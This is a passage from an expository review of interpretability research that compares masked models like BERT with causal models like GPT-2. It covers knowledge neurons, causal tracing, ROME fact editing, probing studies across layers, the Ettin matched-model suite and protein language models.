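3. For each version, keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the best one.
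4. Keep only the neurons that most versions have in common, since neurons that respond to a particular wording should drop out.

The score in the second step is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity, and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the activity in brackets. The formula raises the neuron's activity from zero to normal in small steps and adds up the changes in probability. If nothing else is altered, the total is the probability at normal activity minus the probability at zero. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.52 to 0.60 scores 0.08.

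Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, out of 36,864 neurons in the model. They adjusted the threshold in the last step of their method until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the result doesn't show that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact.

Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43. Doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only because they were highly active changed the probability by less than 2%.

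The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09. On new texts from the web, the neurons' average activity was 0.485 when a text mentioned both the subject and the masked answer, and 0.019 when it mentioned the subject but not necessarily the answer.

Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

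### Do these neurons store the facts?

When the paper first appeared, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted in an online discussion that the neurons have some effect on recall, but argued that this is weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Without them, BERT still gives the right answer most of its original probability, so they can't contain everything it has learned about the fact. Even if BERT failed completely without them, that wouldn't prove they stored the fact, because damaging a few parts of a working system can stop it from retrieving information stored elsewhere.

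Christiano also thought that searching directly for neurons whose removal hurts the model's predictions would find mostly the same neurons. The formula supports this, since each neuron's score measures how much switching it off hurts those predictions. The suppression experiment therefore partly repeats the test that selected the neurons. The results on web texts are better evidence because they come from new sentences. But as Christiano pointed out, a neuron chosen for responding to "Ireland", "Dublin" and "capital" together will naturally respond less when one of the three is missing.

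He objected that the editing experiment added the new answer's vector and subtracted the old one's, which should push the prediction the right way almost anywhere in the network. He also complained that the paper gave only three examples and no overall success rate. The later version includes the 34.4% success rate and a comparison with random neurons. That comparison only partly answers his objection, because a random neuron is probably almost inactive on the question, so changing its value would do little. Equally active neurons would have been a fairer control.

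These experiments also do not show that a knowledge neuron does nothing else. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how easily a researcher can wrongly conclude that a neuron has only one function. They fed four collections of sentences through BERT-base and looked at the ten sentences in each that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to dates and historical events. In novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a pocket or bag.

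Neuron 221 was typical, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which mix all the neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

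This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to have hidden states close together, so they resemble each other, but which sentences these are varies between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in the final hidden state at CLS, not neurons inside feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't directly refute Dai and colleagues, who also chose neurons by their effect on an answer, not by which sentences activated them most. But Dai and colleagues tested the neurons mainly on texts about the relevant facts, so those tests don't establish what else activates them.

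### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, thought that researchers had neglected causal models on this question. They studied GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject of a sentence instead of replacing it with another word. It compares three runs:

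- **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal states.
- **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the initial vectors of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
- **Restored run.** They add the same noise but put back one saved state.

The effect of the restored state is the amount by which it raises the probability of "Seattle" above its level in the corrupted run.

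Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

At the subject's last token, restoring the output of the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of the attention heads recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored an early hidden state while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that position corrupted. The early state lost its effect, so it must have been working through those layers. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted did not have the same result.

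Researchers studying causal language models concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject of a prompt, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

In BERT, Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, but they scored neurons only at the masked position, so they could not have found a retrieval step at "Ireland". The masked position corresponds more closely to the end of GPT-2's prompt, where Meng and colleagues also found that late layers matter. The two studies therefore give little reason to think that BERT and GPT-2 store facts in different layers.

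A better reason to expect some difference is that only BERT can use later words when it processes a subject. GPT-2's hidden states at "The Space Needle" can't depend on whether the next words are about a city or an architect, so anything it retrieves there has to be useful for many possible questions. BERT could use the whole question to retrieve only the property it needs.

### Rewriting a fact

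If the middle feed-forward layers store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer. They treat this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. Here, a key is the activity of all the layer's neurons together, not the weights of one neuron.

To place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first runs the model on many short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neurons' activity at the last token, which gives the key $k_*$. Next, it searches for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. It then changes the matrix:

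$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, and using it helps limit the damage to other stored facts. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

For a tiny example, leave out $C$ and let $W$ be a matrix that returns every two-number key unchanged. To make the key (1, 0) return (0, 3), the formula gives

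$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), so that memory is intact. Keys in real models overlap, so an edit usually has some effect on other subjects.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

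| Method | New answer beats the true one | Same, with the question reworded | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After the edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before. Dai and colleagues' method barely worked on GPT-2 XL. The method was designed on BERT-base, a much smaller model, so its failure can't be attributed to causal training alone.

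ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

The ROME formula does not require a causal model, or even a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a state-space model. In GPT-2, the key depends only on the subject and the text before it, so averaging over different openings is enough. Using ROME on BERT would add another difficulty, because the key would also depend on the words after the subject, and an edit based on one wording might fail on another.

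### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them one fact at a time on GPT-J, a causal model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, then edited each one at various layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where that fact had a large tracing effect.

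In GPT-J, causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, did not predict which layer was best to edit. The editing method ROME normally changes layer 6, but many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

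Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. At every other layer tested, ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they used other measures of success, another dataset or GPT-2 XL.

They then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and other editing methods, including ones that change five layers at once. Tracing never improved the prediction of editing success by more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost what tracing does.

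Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up gradually over several layers, and that a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had proposed that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

Causal tracing still has uses despite this result. It measures which hidden states carry information about the answer, and Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of the subject's last token. They object to using it to choose a layer for editing, or using the edit to prove that the tracing was right. Dai and colleagues' editing experiment is limited as evidence about BERT for the same reason.

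Later editing methods build on Meng and colleagues' finding. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested three of them, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, along with ROME, on a two-layer toy model. The researchers edited the first layer because causal tracing gave higher scores to its feed-forward part.

### Testing both kinds of model

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches BERT-base, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for neurons that control grammar, as well as for neurons that control facts. If the method finds "knowledge neurons" for grammar just as easily, it may not be specifically finding where facts are stored.

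Niu and colleagues found one neuron in BERT that appeared in their results for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those", and for no pair with "this" or "that". Switching it off made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can grammatically go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". They concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

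The neurons for grammar were about as concentrated as those for facts and were in the same upper layers of BERT. But switching them off reversed BERT's choice between "that" and "those" in at most 5.2% of sentences. Most of the decision evidently depends on other parts of the network, as Christiano had argued about facts.

The neurons found in masked and causal models don't differ consistently in location. In one test, the models had to choose between a singular and a plural noun after words like "this". Of the 14 neurons found for singular nouns in GPT-2, 11 were in the first layer, while BERT's were mostly in the upper layers. But in a nearly identical test with irregular nouns, such as "mouse" and "mice", only 2 of GPT-2's 9 neurons were in the first layer. In Llama 2, which is also a causal model, the neurons found in both tests were all in the last three of its 32 layers. The location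 depends at least as much on the model and test as on the direction of attention.

Niu and colleagues could not run every test on all three models. They could test the choice between "that" and "those" in "Carl cures ___ horses" only on BERT, because the noun comes after the gap.

They also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. They could not distinguish an early step at the subject from a late step at the end of the prompt for grammar or for many individual facts. Meng and colleagues' two-step account may therefore describe the average across facts better than it describes individual facts.

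Finally, they tested whether ROME's edits carry over to related statements. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another, it recommended seeing a lawyer about a toothache and a dentist about tooth pain. ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the original statements in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

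Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store patterns of words rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. The failed reversals after ROME edits show that an edit can pass the usual tests while leaving much of the model's output about the subject unchanged. They don't reveal how the model stored the original fact, since it may store each direction separately and ROME may have changed only one. Meng and colleagues had already said that changing both directions takes two edits.

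Researchers have since extended the search for knowledge neurons to models that process images as well as text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) measures how well switching off the chosen neurons suppresses the target knowledge and preserves other knowledge. Switching off the neurons chosen by an earlier method preserved other knowledge best but suppressed the target less, which suggests that those neurons had little to do with any specific fact.

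## Do findings about BERT hold for causal models?

If a probe or intervention gives different results on BERT and GPT-2, the difference could have many causes. The models differ in training objective and direction of attention, but also in training text, vocabulary, output head and, in the larger versions, size. A researcher who compares only one model of each kind can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

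Most studies don't compare BERT-style models with causal ones. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers. Of these, 59% examined only models that use context from both sides, 28% examined only causal models, and 13% compared the two.

### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, removed most of these differences by training their own six-layer transformers, one to predict the next token, one to restore corrupted tokens as BERT does, and one to translate English into German. The models had the same shape, vocabulary and starting parameters, and learned from the same 5.8 million English sentences. For translation, they analysed only the encoder, which uses context from both sides.

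The causal and masked models still differ in both their training objective and their direction of attention. The translation encoder helps separate these differences because it attends in both directions, like the masked model, but is trained on a different objective.

Voita and colleagues wanted to measure how much information a hidden state contains about the token at its position. Hidden states almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers grouped the states for five million occurrences of common tokens into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between the token and the cluster, which is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token.

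Suppose the only tokens are "is" and "are", and both are equally common, so the uncertainty about the token is 1 bit. If every cluster contains only one of the words, knowing the cluster removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every cluster is a 90–10 mixture, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If every cluster is half and half, the mutual information is zero.

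The causal model lost information about the input token from layer to layer. This is expected, because knowing that the token is "cabinet", for example, doesn't help much in predicting "are". The translation encoder lost less, presumably because the decoder needs this information to translate the words.

In the masked model, information about the token fell at first but rose again in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the two stages context encoding and token reconstruction. A position can regain information about its token because the hidden states of the surrounding words contain clues about that token.

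The causal and masked models may be more alike than this suggests. In a second test, Voita and colleagues looked at positions in the masked model where a random token had replaced the original. Information about the random token decreased across the layers, while information about the original increased. In the causal model, information about the current token likewise decreased while information about the next token increased. Both models replace information about their input with information about their output, but when the text is unaltered, a masked model's correct output is the same token as its input.

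They checked the result with a method that needs no estimate of mutual information. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word such as "is" with 9,000 occurrences of words the model might confuse with it, such as "are" and "was". For each hidden state of "is", they counted how many of the most similar states also belonged to "is". These counts followed almost the same curves as the mutual information estimates.

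Another measure compared whole layers by how closely a linear transformation could map one model's hidden states onto another's. Changing the training objective made much more difference than changing the random starting parameters. The masked model and the translation encoder were closer to each other than either was to the causal model. This may be because both attend in both directions, or because both have to represent the current word, either to restore it or to translate it. However, the translation encoder never rebuilt the token, so attention in both directions isn't enough for rebuilding.

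One apparent difference between causal and masked models came from whether their training text was corrupted. To measure a word's influence, Voita and colleagues stopped the other words from attending to it in one layer and recorded how much those words' hidden states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence throughout the causal model, but not in the masked model's lower layers. The researchers suspected that training on corrupted text had taught the masked model not to rely on any one word too early. When they retrained the causal and translation models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. Someone comparing BERT with GPT-2 could easily have attributed the difference to the direction of attention.

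It is less clear whether BERT itself rebuilds its tokens. In Li and Subramani's probes, information about a word's dictionary form faded with depth in BERT and DeBERTa. However, using linear probes to look for dictionary forms is a different test from looking for clusters of tokens. BERT's output head also has an extra layer, which could do some of the rebuilding after the last hidden state. The version of DeBERTa they probed was trained to detect replaced tokens instead of restoring them, so rebuilding tokens was less useful for its task.

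### How much does context change a word?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of BERT-base, GPT-2 small and the recurrent model ELMo. It used the same sentences and measures for all three, but it was not a controlled comparison.

The main measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a word has the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in $n$ different sentences, its self-similarity is

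$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j, h_k)$$

A model that ignored context would score 1. But a high score means little if all words have similar vectors, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of randomly chosen words. That average was high in GPT-2, at about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer, where all the vectors lie in a very narrow cone.

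After the subtraction, these were the patterns:

| Measure | ELMo | BERT-base | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity of a word in higher layers | falls | falls | falls to almost 0 |
| Similarity of words in the same sentence | rises with depth | mostly falls, but stays above random words | about the same as random words |
| Variance of a word's states that one fixed vector explains | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |

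The last row is evidence that these models don't simply choose from a short list of senses for each word. Words such as "the" and "of", which have almost no distinct senses, were among the most sensitive to context.

The subtraction makes the comparison between BERT and GPT-2 less reliable. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so if random words have a similarity of 0.99, the adjusted self-similarity can't be higher than 0.01, even in a model that ignores context. GPT-2's last layer would therefore score close to zero however much its representations depended on context. The result for words in the same sentence is more convincing in layers 2 to 8, where a baseline of 0.6 leaves more room for a difference.

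Ethayarajh also reduced each word's hidden states to a single fixed vector, the direction that explained the most variance among them. On one word-similarity test, vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.174 for GPT-2's first layer. BERT's lower layers are therefore a better source of general-purpose word vectors than GPT-2's, at least by this method.

Later work suggests that the narrow cone is not a general property of causal models. Li and Subramani counted how many directions account for most of the variation in each layer's hidden states. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number fell sharply in the middle layers, where a few entries in the hidden states were also unusually large. The largest entry reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. There was no such fall in BERT and DeBERTa, or in the causal models Llama,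 Gemma and OLMo 2.

One large number can make unrelated vectors look alike. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first number they are at right angles. This effect probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-2's vectors look alike, because the number of directions they use rises again in the last layers, where Ethayarajh found the narrowest cone.

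### Does the type of model predict performance?

*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 29 models from eight families on fill-in-the-blank questions. In one test, the model must choose "younger" or "older" to compare a 41-year-old with a 42-year-old. A masked model can score both words at the blank. GPT-2 can't use the text after the blank, so Lialin and colleagues inserted each word and compared the probabilities of the complete sentences.

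These are some of the results without fine-tuning, in percent. T5 is an encoder-decoder, which reads its input in both directions and writes its output from left to right. Always giving the most common answer would score about 50 on each test.

| Model | Type | Comparing ages | Comparing sizes of objects | Choosing "not" or "really" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | masked | 50.6 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
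| RoBERTa-large | masked | 98.6 | 87.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-2 large | causal | 69.6 | 50.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | causal | 51.9 | 52.6 | 60.6 |
| T5 XL | encoder-decoder | 100.0 | 90.0 | 68.4 |
| T5 v1.1 XL | encoder-decoder | 49.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 |

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have almost the same architecture and objective, but their scores on ages are 48 points apart. The two versions of T5 are just as far apart. BERT-large and GPT-2 XL both do little better than guessing, so someone who tested only BERT would have underestimated masked models.

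Lialin and colleagues conclude that size, amount of training data, architecture and direction of attention don't predict performance on these tests. RoBERTa had ten times as much training text as BERT, but this alone doesn't seem to explain its success. BART, an encoder-decoder trained on the same text as RoBERTa, scored only 50.8 on object sizes.

The conclusion about size is stronger than the evidence supports. Lialin and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and accuracy for GPT-2 or ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), but each calculation used at most four models, too few to rule out a real effect. T5 was the exception, with larger versions doing better on most tests, though Lialin and colleagues call these correlations anecdotal because the samples are small. Every model that scored above 80% on the age test was a large version of its family.

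The evidence on direction is also thin. All the purely causal models were versions of GPT-2 or its close copy GPT-Neo, and they needed a different scoring method. The scores were also sensitive to trivial changes. On one test of everyday knowledge, BERT scored 3% without a full stop at the end of the sentence and 52.9% with one. The study shows that direction alone is a poor guide to performance, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

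BERT's results on negation do not represent either BERT-style models or causal models in general. BERT failed every simple negated sentence in Ettinger's test, but RoBERTa-large got a third of them right, and the GPT-2 models got between 17% and 39%. These scores are still poor, and some of the correct answers may be accidental, since one version of ALBERT got 28% right but changed its answer in only 5.5% of cases when "not" was added.

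Masked models seem to do better than causal models on grammar. Graichen and colleagues collected results from 25 papers that used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Models that use context from both sides tended to choose the grammatical sentence more often, as did larger models and those with more training data. Part of the advantage may come from the test, because a masked model can use the whole sentence when it scores each word.

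### Ettin, a set of matched pairs

The best models for separating such causes are the Ettin suite, released in July 2025. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of masked and causal models with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in each pair have the same shape and were trained on the same data, and they differ only in objective and attention.

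Masked models did better than causal models at classification and at retrieving relevant documents. For example, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while a causal model with 400 million scored 88.2. Causal models did better on average at tasks designed for text generators.

The results behind that average varied by test. On a multiple-choice science test usually given to causal models, the 400-million-parameter masked model scored 35.6 and its causal counterpart 33.6. The causal models' large gains came on other tests, such as answering trivia questions from memory. Which type of model does better seems to depend more on what the test requires than on whether people call it generative.

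Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens. This didn't close the gaps. At 400 million parameters, a causal model converted this way scored 41.4 on retrieval, compared with 42.2 for the original masked model. The extra training was about 2.5% of the original 2 trillion tokens, so a longer conversion might do better.

They also tested which pronouns the models prefer in sentences about people's occupations. Both kinds of model favoured male pronouns, but the masked models chose neutral ones much more often. This difference may come from the scoring, since the masked models filled in a blank while the causal models compared whole sentences. It can't come from the training data, which was the same for both.

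The two models in each Ettin pair share the same data, size and vocabulary, so comparing them is a far better way to test old findings than comparing BERT with GPT-2. The comparison still can't separate the effect of the objective from that of attention, because both differ within each pair. Weller and colleagues also released more than 200 training checkpoints for each model, so a researcher could run the same probe on both members of a pair at different points in training.

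Interpretability researchers seem to have made little use of this so far. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used Ettin models to study expressions such as "let alone" and "much less", but it tested the models' answers, not their hidden states. The 400-million-parameter masked model scored 92.5 on average, the 1-billion-parameter one 76.6 and BERT-base 48.7. At some points early in training, both a masked and a causal Ettin model improved sharply on plausible sentences without improving on implausible ones. The models may have been relying on general world knowledge instead of what the expressions mean.

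### Do the same layers do the same work?

Probes find syntax most easily in BERT's middle layers. *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (Lee, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small captures syntax in its first two or three layers. These findings rest on different kinds of evidence, so they may not contradict each other.

Lee and colleagues used sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". For each head, they calculated the share of attention that runs between the words of the cause and the words of the effect:

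$$P_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} a_{ij}}{\sum_{i} \sum_{j} a_{ij}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two clauses. The heads with the highest shares were mostly in the first two or three layers, while heads that attended to "because" or "so" were more spread out.

This measure does not use a parse tree. A head that connects "gifts" with "fair" counts as much as one that connects "wants" with "went", and neither connection has to follow a grammatical relation. So the result shows where words in one clause attend to words in the other, and GPT-2 could still represent sentence structure most clearly in its middle layers.

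Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, directly tested a BERTology claim about layers. If GPT-2's layers work like BERT's, the early ones should detect positive and negative words and the middle ones should take account of context. Hatua used activation patching on pairs of sentences that differed in sentiment, and a linear probe on the last layer to determine whether the patched model treated a sentence as positive or negative.

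The first part of the prediction held. In the first four layers, the effect of a word such as "wonderful" was strongest at the word's own position and varied little between contexts. The second part did not. Across 8,000 pairs with changes in context, such as "nice" and "not nice", 8 of the 14 kinds of change had their largest effect in the last layer. The others peaked in the first three layers, and none peaked in layers 5 to 8. (The paper lists one kind of change in both groups.)

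The middle layers (5 to 8) still accounted for 39% of the total effect, compared with 46% for the last four layers and 15% for the first four. The location of the probe may also have favoured late layers, because a change to the last layer reaches the probe directly, while later layers can weaken or repair a change made earlier. Hatua's results therefore show that the effects of context don't peak in the middle layers, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-2 processes context mostly in its last layers.

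When the words were visible, Elazar and colleagues' deletions in BERT had also done the most harm near the top. The method seems to matter as much as the model:

| Study | Model | Measurement | Layers with the largest effect or best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT-base | probe for parse trees | 7 of 12 |
| Elazar and colleagues | BERT-base | harm from deleting parts of speech, words visible | 11 of 12 |
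| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | attention between grammatically related words | 3 to 5 of 12 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 small | attention between clauses | first 2 or 3 of 12 |
| Hatua | GPT-2 small | effect of patching on a sentiment probe | mostly 12 of 12 |

Both interventions, one in each family, point to late layers, while the measures based on attention and parse trees point to lower ones. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) similarly notes that methods vary across the wider literature, where studies may score a probe, compare two layers' hidden states, or describe their geometry. The studies compared here also looked at different things, including sentiment and syntax. Together, these differences could explain the whole disagreement.

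A fairer test would use one method on both kinds of model, as Voita and colleagues did. They examined grammatical labels that specify what a word can combine with on its left and right. In the causal model, hidden states first became more informative about the left part of the label, but this information declined as information about the right part increased. In the masked model, information about the whole label declined in the upper layers.

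This suggests why syntax might peak below the top layer in both families. A model first has to gather information from the context and then turn it into a prediction, which doesn't require all of that information. But the models had only six layers, so we can't tell from them whether the peak falls at the same depth in BERT and GPT-2.

The same parse-tree probe has a different target in a causal model than in BERT. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracked how BERT's representation of a parse tree develops across layers. Small parts, such as the subject phrase, tended to appear in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents. The paper treats GPT-2 separately because a causal model builds a sentence word by word as well as layer by layer.

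### What newer causal models add

Li and Subramani's study of 25 models gives the best evidence that a BERT finding about grammar also holds for modern causal models. Their inflection probes worked at every layer in both families, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6, so they weren't just memorising words. Selectivity for dictionary forms was close to zero, so the high accuracy in early layers may be weak evidence of how the models represent a word's meaning.

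They also tried to change a word's inflection by adding a vector to its hidden state, such as one meant to turn "jumped" into "jumping". This usually worked in both families, but they judged success with the probe, not by the words the model then predicted. The result therefore shows that the same directions separate inflections in many sentences, but not that the models use those directions to predict words.

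Layer results can also depend on how far a model has been trained. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of Pythia 6.9B's hidden states lay along average vectors for syntax and for meaning. The syntactic part peaked much earlier in training than the semantic part, which built up mostly in the central layers. At one early checkpoint, the syntactic part was also distributed across the layers differently than in the finished model. The middle layers of this causal model therefore carry semantic information, whereas a strict reading of the BERT pipeline would reserve them for syntax.

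Probe accuracy may reveal little about a model's performance. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe and found that their accuracy did not explain how well models did on grammar tests. Finding the same syntactic information in BERT-style and causal models is therefore only weak evidence that they use it in the same way. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on interventions instead of probes.

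In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), causal models gave more total attention to a block of repeated words as the number of repetitions grew, while the masked model did not. The training objective is a plausible explanation for this difference, but the comparison included only four models, one of them masked, which is too few to establish it.

The table below sorts the main findings by whether they hold in both families. "Matched" means the models had the same training text and architecture.

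| Finding | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probes can read inflection at every layer | shared | Li and Subramani, unmatched |
| A word's vector depends more on context in higher layers | shared | Ethayarajh, unmatched |
| Information about grammatical context fades towards the top | shared | Voita and colleagues, matched |
| Heads put much of their attention on a sink token | shared, but usually on different tokens | Clark and colleagues; Vig and Belinkov |
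| Adding "not" often leaves the answer unchanged | shared | Kassner and Schütze, unmatched |
| The top layers rebuild the current token | different: masked only | Voita and colleagues, matched |
| Better classification and retrieval | different: masked models lead | Weller and colleagues, matched |
| Better average results on generative tasks | different: causal models lead | Weller and colleagues, matched |
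| Random words have nearly identical vectors in the last layer | different: GPT-2 but not BERT | Ethayarajh, unmatched |
| Tagging, parsing and coreference improve in that order | untested on matched models | Tenney and colleagues, BERT only |
| Single heads specialise in particular grammatical relations | untested on matched models | Clark and colleagues, BERT only |
| Name movers and induction heads complete a sentence with the right name | untested in BERT | Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 only |

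## Are masked models still in use, and who studies them now?

Developers still use masked models where they need a label, a score or a vector instead of new text. A moderation system, for example, has to classify every post on a website, so a small model that reads the whole post at once is a sensible choice. Search is another common use, and in 2026 Vast and colleagues examined BERT-based cross-encoders used for it.

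BERT itself is dated, partly because it can process only 512 tokens at a time. Its best-known replacement is ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens, and it can process 8,192 at a time. They report state-of-the-art results on many classification and retrieval tasks, and argue that masked models still offer a better balance of size and performance on these tasks than larger causal models.

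ModernBERT isn't always faster than BERT. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), which adapts the model to medical text, reports that BERT processed 98,100 tokens per second on texts of exactly 512 tokens, while ModernBERT processed 76,200. ModernBERT was faster when the texts varied in length, as real ones do. Researchers who want to repeat an old BERT experiment can choose from several recent masked models, including ModernBERT and those in the Ettin suite.

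### Masked models of proteins

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, and a protein language model treats each letter as a token. ESM-2, a widely studied example, was trained much like BERT, to predict a hidden 15% of the amino acids from the rest. Masked training suits proteins because an amino acid's role depends on its neighbours in both directions, and often on distant parts of the chain that end up nearby when the protein folds.

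As early as 2020, Jesse Vig, who had also studied GPT-2's attention, and several colleagues applied BERTology to proteins by examining attention heads in BERT-style protein models. They found that some heads connected amino acids that were far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein.

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few learned features. *InterPLM* (2024) ran 5 million proteins through the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. It trained 20 autoencoders per layer with different settings, each turning a hidden state of 320 numbers into 10,240 possible features, and compared the features with biologists' annotations of known proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotated concept, such as a binding site, compared with up to 46 single neurons. The matching features covered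 up to 143 concepts, and the matching neurons up to 15.

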